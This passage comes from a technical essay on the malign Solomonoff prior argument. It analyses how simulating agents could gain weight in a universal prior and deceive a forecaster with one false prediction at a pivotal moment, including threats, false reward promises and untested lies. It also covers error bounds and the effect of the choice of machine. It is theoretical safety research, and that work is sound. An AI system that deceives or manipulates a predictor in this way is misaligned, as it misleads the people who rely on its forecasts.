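Some of these demands correspond to steps in Cohen's table, where he gave 18 bits for agents to emerge and 15 for the decision to output the updated prior. Wyeth doesn't give numbers, but any demand that excludes some candidates also adds bits. If only one simple universe in ten met each of the six demands on Adversaria, and the demands were independent, they would add about 20 bits. The demands are probably not independent. For example, a civilisation that cares more about other universes is more likely to build the computers it needs to study them.

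Wyeth compares the argument to one that might persuade someone who believes minds are separate from matter. Such a person, surprised to be a thinking being rather than a rock, might conclude that another thinking being created the world and takes a personal interest in people. Wyeth had thought Occam's razor would rule out this reasoning under the universal prior. He now thinks the reasoning carries more weight under the prior than it does with people, because the prior has no built-in assumption that its data will come from a robot's sensor.

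He concludes that the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but that Adversaria doesn't greatly outweigh the alternatives at the start and loses weight as data accumulate. He guesses that agents probably don't control the prior in practice. Dai's example shows that simulators need not make an explanation much longer, but it assumes that both universes have the same laws and similarly simple starting conditions. When the laws differ, the result depends on the lengths of particular programs that nobody has written.

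### What another machine would change

All these lengths also depend on the choice of universal machine, and Cohen didn't specify one. Suppose his revised estimates are exactly right for machine A, so that the direct program takes 30 bits and the agents' program takes 81. A designer could build a machine B that runs the agents' program if its input begins with a 0. If the input begins with a 1, B treats the rest as a program for A. On B, the agents' program takes one bit, and every other program for A becomes only one bit longer. The direct program therefore takes 31 bits, 30 more than the agents' program.

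Machine B is contrived, since its designer put all 81 bits of the agents' program into it, but much smaller changes can reverse the result. If the additive constant between two machines is c bits, one program can become c bits shorter while the other becomes c bits longer, so the gap can change by up to 2c. A constant of 26 bits could therefore reverse the gap of 51 bits, and a constant of 34 could reverse the gap of 66. At eight bits per character, 26 bits are just over three characters. Xu's imaginary version of Python differed from the ordinary one by about forty letters, or 320 bits.

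An additive constant only limits how much the gap between the two programs' lengths can change. Most changes of machine probably lengthen or shorten both programs somewhat, so part of the effect cancels. Reversing which program is shorter requires a machine that shortens one kind of program relative to the other.

Reasonable machines can differ in this way. A machine whose basic operation updates every cell of a grid according to its neighbours could describe a universe like the Game of Life in very few bits, which would help the agents. A machine with a built-in instruction for running one of its own programs, like Python's exec, would help the direct program, because it would provide the interpreter that Christiano thought would take so many bits. His claim that interpreters take more bits than simple universes may therefore be true on the first machine and false on the second.

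In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu extends the exec example by supposing that the altered Python has security features that ordinary Python lacks. The shortest programs would bypass them, because they would all run through exec. Xu infers that when one language gives access to another, the shortest program for a string may take a roundabout route and behave in ways its user did not intend. Agents in a simulated universe might provide such a route, but so might an interpreter that a direct program finds there.

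Forecasters don't choose their machines at random either. A commenter on Wyeth's essay suggested that people build machines that look simple under their own laws of physics. Some other universes might then have shorter descriptions on such a machine than the forecaster's own universe does. If agents in those universes concentrate on such forecasters, we can infer little about the forecasters most at risk from an average gap between the direct program and the agents.

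A forecaster that only predicts is partly protected from a bad choice of machine, because changing the machine changes the bound on its total prediction error by at most a constant. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* reports that no such theorem is known for AIXI, which also chooses actions, and describes cases in which a bad choice of machine makes AIXI misbehave drastically. AIXI's actions determine what it observes, so it may never collect the data that would correct for the bad choice.

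## How evidence changes the weights

Data change the odds between two hypotheses only where their predictions differ. The odds between a program with agents and the intended generator therefore stay at their original value as long as both print exactly what the camera records.

The same rule covers hypotheses that give probabilities. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, updates their weights by Bayes' rule. If hypotheses A and B gave the data x probabilities of A(x) and B(x), then

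odds after x = odds before x × A(x)/B(x).

Suppose A gives every bit a 60% chance of being a 1, and B gives it 50%. Each 1 then shifts the log odds toward A by about 0.26 bits, and each 0 shifts them back by 0.32. If 60% of the bits really are 1s, A gains about 0.03 bits per observation on average. If B started with a million-to-one lead, or 20 bits, A catches up after about 690 observations. If both had assigned 60%, the odds would never have changed.

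A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* concluded that data cannot correct a prior that gives simulators too much weight, because someone inside a perfect simulation sees the same things as someone outside it. Another commenter pointed out that learning begins as soon as the simulation predicts something different, such as a promised reward that never arrives. Threats can stay credible for longer, since a forecaster who always obeys never learns whether the punishment was real. The first commenter replied that the forecaster may do something irreversible to earn the reward before discovering that the promise was false.

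### Solomonoff's limit on total error

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that predictions based on the universal prior cannot go on being badly wrong. Let μ be the true source of the data, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. At each step, take the probability that M gives to a 1, subtract the probability that μ gives to it, and square the difference. The expected sum of these squares over all steps is at most

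(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

apart from an additive constant. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, states the result in this form for the rescaled version of M that is an ordinary probability distribution. Researchers still judge predictors this way. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) uses the sum of squared errors as its main criterion, though it adds the differences for both possible bits, which doubles the limit.

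The proof uses the fact that μ is one of the hypotheses in the mixture, with a weight of about 2^(-K(μ)). M therefore gives any data at least 2^(-K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives them. This means M loses at most K(μ) bits compared with μ, which is the limit on total error mentioned earlier. The probability of a stream is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the total loss is the sum of the losses at each step. At each step, the squared difference is at most half the expected loss in natural logarithms. Converting the total from bits to natural logarithms multiplies it by ln 2, which gives the limit on the sum of the squared differences.

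*A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves a version of the limit that uses the total weight of all the codes for μ instead of just the shortest one. If a source has sixteen equally short codes, its limit is based on four fewer bits.

If K(μ) is 500, the limit is 500 × 0.3466, or about 173. An error of 0.5 in a probability counts 0.25 toward this limit, so the expected number of steps at which M makes an error that large is at most about 690. For errors of 0.1 or more, the expected number is at most about 17,300.

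The limit is tighter for a deterministic source. Each time M assigns the true bit a probability below one half, it loses more than one of the 500 bits it can lose in total, so this happens fewer than 500 times. According to *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), the probability M assigns to the wrong bit at step t is below 1/t for all but a vanishing fraction of steps.

Errors can have an infinite sum even when their squares have a finite one. If M were off by 1/t at every step t, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the errors themselves would have an infinite sum. Hutter points out that Solomonoff's result alone would therefore allow infinitely many wrong guesses where someone who knew μ would make only a few, and he proves a separate limit that rules this out. Suppose two people guess each bit at random, one using the probabilities from μ and the other using those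 from M. If K(μ) is 500 and the first person expects to make 10,000 wrong guesses, the second can expect to make at most about 3,000 more.

These limits apply to averages over the streams that μ might generate, but a single stream is unlikely to exceed them by much. For a related measure of error, Hutter gives a limit of K(μ) × ln 2, which is about 347 for a 500-bit source. The probability that the total error exceeds this limit by 20 or more is less than one in 20,000.

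### One wrong prediction at a chosen moment

Like the limit for programs with a fixed running time, Solomonoff's limit doesn't restrict when errors occur. If the camera is certain to record a 0 next and M assigns a probability of 99.9% to a 1, the squared error is 0.998, which leaves about 172 of the 173 that the limit allows.

Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, state that M is too universal to give useful guarantees about particular steps. Narrower methods do give such guarantees. For example, a statistician who assumes that observations are independent repetitions of the same experiment can typically expect an error of about 1/√n after n observations. M, however, allows for every computable source, including those that behave one way for a billion steps and then change.

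Their paper also limits the errors still to come after someone has seen the first l bits, x. The expected future loss, in bits, is at most

K(μ | x) + K(l),

again apart from a constant. The first term can shrink quickly. Suppose a source sends the same random-looking picture of 512 by 512 pixels again and again, and treats each picture as a single symbol. The picture takes about 6.3 million bits to describe, so Solomonoff's original limit is enormous. After one picture, x contains everything there is to know about the source, and the limit on future loss drops to a constant.

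The second term allows for a very poor prediction. Describing a typical step number near one million takes up to about 29 bits, so even if the past reveals the source completely, the limit permits a prediction that gives the true outcome a chance of one in 500 million. Chernov and colleagues show that such a loss can occur, using a source that prints l zeros and then only ones. After l zeros, the probability M gives to a 1 is at most about 2^(-K(l)), because "zeros for ever" is a much shorter description than "zeros until step l".

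Solomonoff's result limits how often agents can deceive the same forecaster, though agents who want to change the outcome of one war need to do so only once. If the agents' program outweighs the intended generator 1,000 to 1 when it prints a false bit, M gives the true bit a probability of about one in a thousand and loses about ten bits. The data then rule out the agents' program. With a 500-bit source, errors of this size can happen at most about 50 times, because after that no agents have enough weight left to cause another.

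Some false predictions don't count towards the limit on error because no data test them. In the argument about fixed time limits under Wyeth's essay, the commenter who worried about programs with goals of their own also said these programs could lie about options nobody is likely to choose. For example, if a program falsely predicts that a peace offer would lead to disaster, the forecaster may never make the offer, and the prediction then goes untested. The commenter was willing to pay perhaps $400 for a convincing explanation of why limits on error would exclude such programs.

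Christiano accepted that enough observations would rule out even programs that wait for a late time or a particular pattern before printing anything. But if the agents in those programs chose to deceive the forecaster, the observations would rule out the programs only after the prediction that mattered.

### Christiano's case that agents gain weight

Before the false prediction, Christiano expected data to help the agents. His argument uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to what actually happened. Imagine picking at random one of the places where someone uses the prior to make an important decision, with more important places more likely to come up. Let q be the resulting distribution over the strings that people are predicting. If the strings come from q, no other distribution has a higher average log score than q itself. The average lead of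 q over a rival r is

Σ q(x) × log₂(q(x)/r(x)),

which is never negative, and is zero only if r is the same as q. Agents who output strings in the proportions of q should therefore gain weight as data accumulate, on average over all these places.

Suppose four cameras are equally important, and the first bit is 1 at three of them and 0 at the fourth. The agents give a 1 a probability of 75%, while a rival gives it 50%. The agents gain about 0.58 bits on the rival at each of the first three cameras and lose one bit at the fourth. Their average gain is about 0.19 bits, but the forecaster at the fourth camera now gives them less weight than before.

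The average also depends on comparing q with the same rival on every stream. The intended generator for one camera predicts that camera's data perfectly and fails on almost every other stream, so q easily beats it on average but cannot beat it at that camera. If the camera has a share of 2^(-20) in q, the agents lose 20 bits to its intended generator while the data distinguish the camera from the other important streams. The earlier comparison already counted these 20 bits as part of the agents' description, so they should not be subtracted again. Once the data have identified the camera, the two programs predict the same bits and their odds stop changing.

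Cohen accepted the argument only for agents who had gained control of their universe's entire output and deliberately made it resemble a sample from q. He thought such agents had little weight to begin with. The argument may explain how agents gain a forecaster's trust, but they lose the advantage it describes when they use that trust to deceive someone, because a false bit departs from q.

### Wyeth's case that they lose it

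Wyeth considers one forecaster over a long time. The forecaster may be in any of many simulations, each departing from ordinary physics at a different moment. Wyeth treats them all as a single hypothesis, that the forecaster is in a simulation and someone will interfere at an unknown time. Whenever a likely moment passes without interference, some of the simulations are ruled out. If the hypothesis gives each such moment a 10% chance of interference, it loses about 0.15 bits whenever one passes without any, or about 30 bits after 200 of them.

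Wyeth argues that these moments must become rare. He takes moments worth interfering with to have short descriptions, and few moments can have them. There are 2^j strings of j bits, so at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^k = 2^(k+1) - 1

moments have a description of k bits or fewer. The forecaster should therefore eventually learn that it is not in a simulation of this kind. Wyeth concedes that this takes a long time, because the complexity of a moment grows very slowly as time passes. The table shows how slowly if each second counts as one moment.

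| Longest description allowed | Most moments it can cover | Share of seconds in a century | Share of seconds in a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2.1 million | 0.07% | 0.000007% |
| 30 bits | 2.1 billion | 68% | 0.007% |
| 40 bits | 2.2 trillion | no limit | 7% |

If the simulators care about moments that take up to 40 bits to describe, the count does not exclude any second of the first century. The premise is also doubtful, because a war may begin at a moment with no short description, and simulators who cared about the war would have a reason to interfere then. Wyeth mentions that a pivotal moment could be defined as one with a short description, but he reserves the term for moments that the simulators also care about.

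#### Dai's restarted simulations

In his reply to Wyeth's earlier objections, Dai had already suggested how the simulators could avoid this loss. After interfering with a simulation and seeing the result, they can stop it and use the computer to run a new one from an undisturbed copy of the forecaster's world. Suppose they run a trillion simulations and interfere with a tenth of the undisturbed ones at each crucial moment. Without restarts, about 27 million would be undisturbed after 100 such moments, whereas restarts would keep the number at a trillion. Dai concluded that the simulations' combined weight does not fall relative to the real world's, however long the forecaster goes without seeing interference.

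That conclusion is too strong if weight means weight in M. Every program has its full weight before any data arrive, including programs that read from simulations nobody will start for another thousand years, so a restart adds no weight. Each act of interference rules out some programs, so the total weight of the programs that still match the data can only fall.

The simulators' weight may fall very little over a limited period. If they divided it equally among interventions at 1,000 moments, they would lose half of it, or one bit, once the first 500 had passed without an intervention. They cannot divide it equally among infinitely many moments. Part of a proof by Chernov and colleagues shows that, for any computable stream, the programs that match it until step l and then print the wrong bit have a total weight of at most a constant times 2^(-K(l)). A string that first goes wrong at step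 3 cannot be the beginning of one that first goes wrong at step 5, so the weights for all steps add up to at most 1. The coding theorem then gives the limit for each step.

This confirms Wyeth's conclusion about the long run, with or without restarts, but it is of little use to a real forecaster. The constants in the proof give an upper bound of about 2^(2K(μ) - K(l)) on the probability that M gives to a wrong bit at step l. For a 500-bit source, this bound is below 1 only when l takes more than 1,000 bits to describe, so l must have almost 300 digits.

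The loss can also be extremely slow. Suppose the simulators interfere once, at some second of the recording. Number the seconds from the start, and let the weight of each depend on the length of its codeword. The codeword gives the number of binary digits in the second's number, written in the simple code for integers described earlier, followed by the digits without the leading 1. After 2^31 seconds, or about 68 years, the seconds still to come have 1/32 of the original weight, so the simulators have lost five bits. They lose the sixth after almost 300 billion years. The weights 2^(-K(l)) fall at least as slowly, apart from a constant factor.

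Christiano's claim and Wyeth's can both be true because they concern different averages. Christiano averages over many forecasters, weighted by importance, while the agents are still predicting honestly. Wyeth follows a single forecaster through time and counts the occasions when interference was likely but did not happen. Dai's trillion is a different quantity, the number of simulations running at one moment.

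### What a lost bit does to a prediction

Agents lose one bit of their lead over the intended generator when evidence halves their weight, and also when they decide to act in only half of the cases. How much this changes a prediction depends on the size of the lead. If the agents have r times the weight of the intended generator, and all other programs have negligible weight, the agents' share of the total weight is r/(r + 1).

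| Agents' lead | Share | Share after one halving |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 90.9% | 83.3% |
| 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 50.0% |

The first row is Christiano's reply to Cohen's example of the $100 shoes. Christiano added that anyone who expects the intended generator to outweigh the agents, despite being X bits longer, has to argue that the agents would act in fewer than 2^(-X) of the cases. If the intended generator is ten bits longer, the agents need to act in only about one case in a thousand to match its weight.

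The halving in the last row can change what the forecaster does. Hutter uses the loss from each mistake to calculate the probability at which a forecaster should switch actions. If wrongly preparing for a 1 loses three units and wrongly preparing for a 0 loses two, the forecaster should prepare for a 1 only when the probability of a 1 is above 60%. Agents who want the forecaster to prepare for a 1 succeed with a lead of 2 to 1, but fail once that lead is halved. With a lead of 1,000 to 1, they would succeed even after the halving.

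The effect of the five bits lost over 68 years also depends on the size of the agents' lead. A lead of 1,000 to 1 falls to about 31 to 1, which still gives the agents 97% of the weight. A lead of 2 to 1 becomes a deficit of 1 to 16, and their share falls to 6%.
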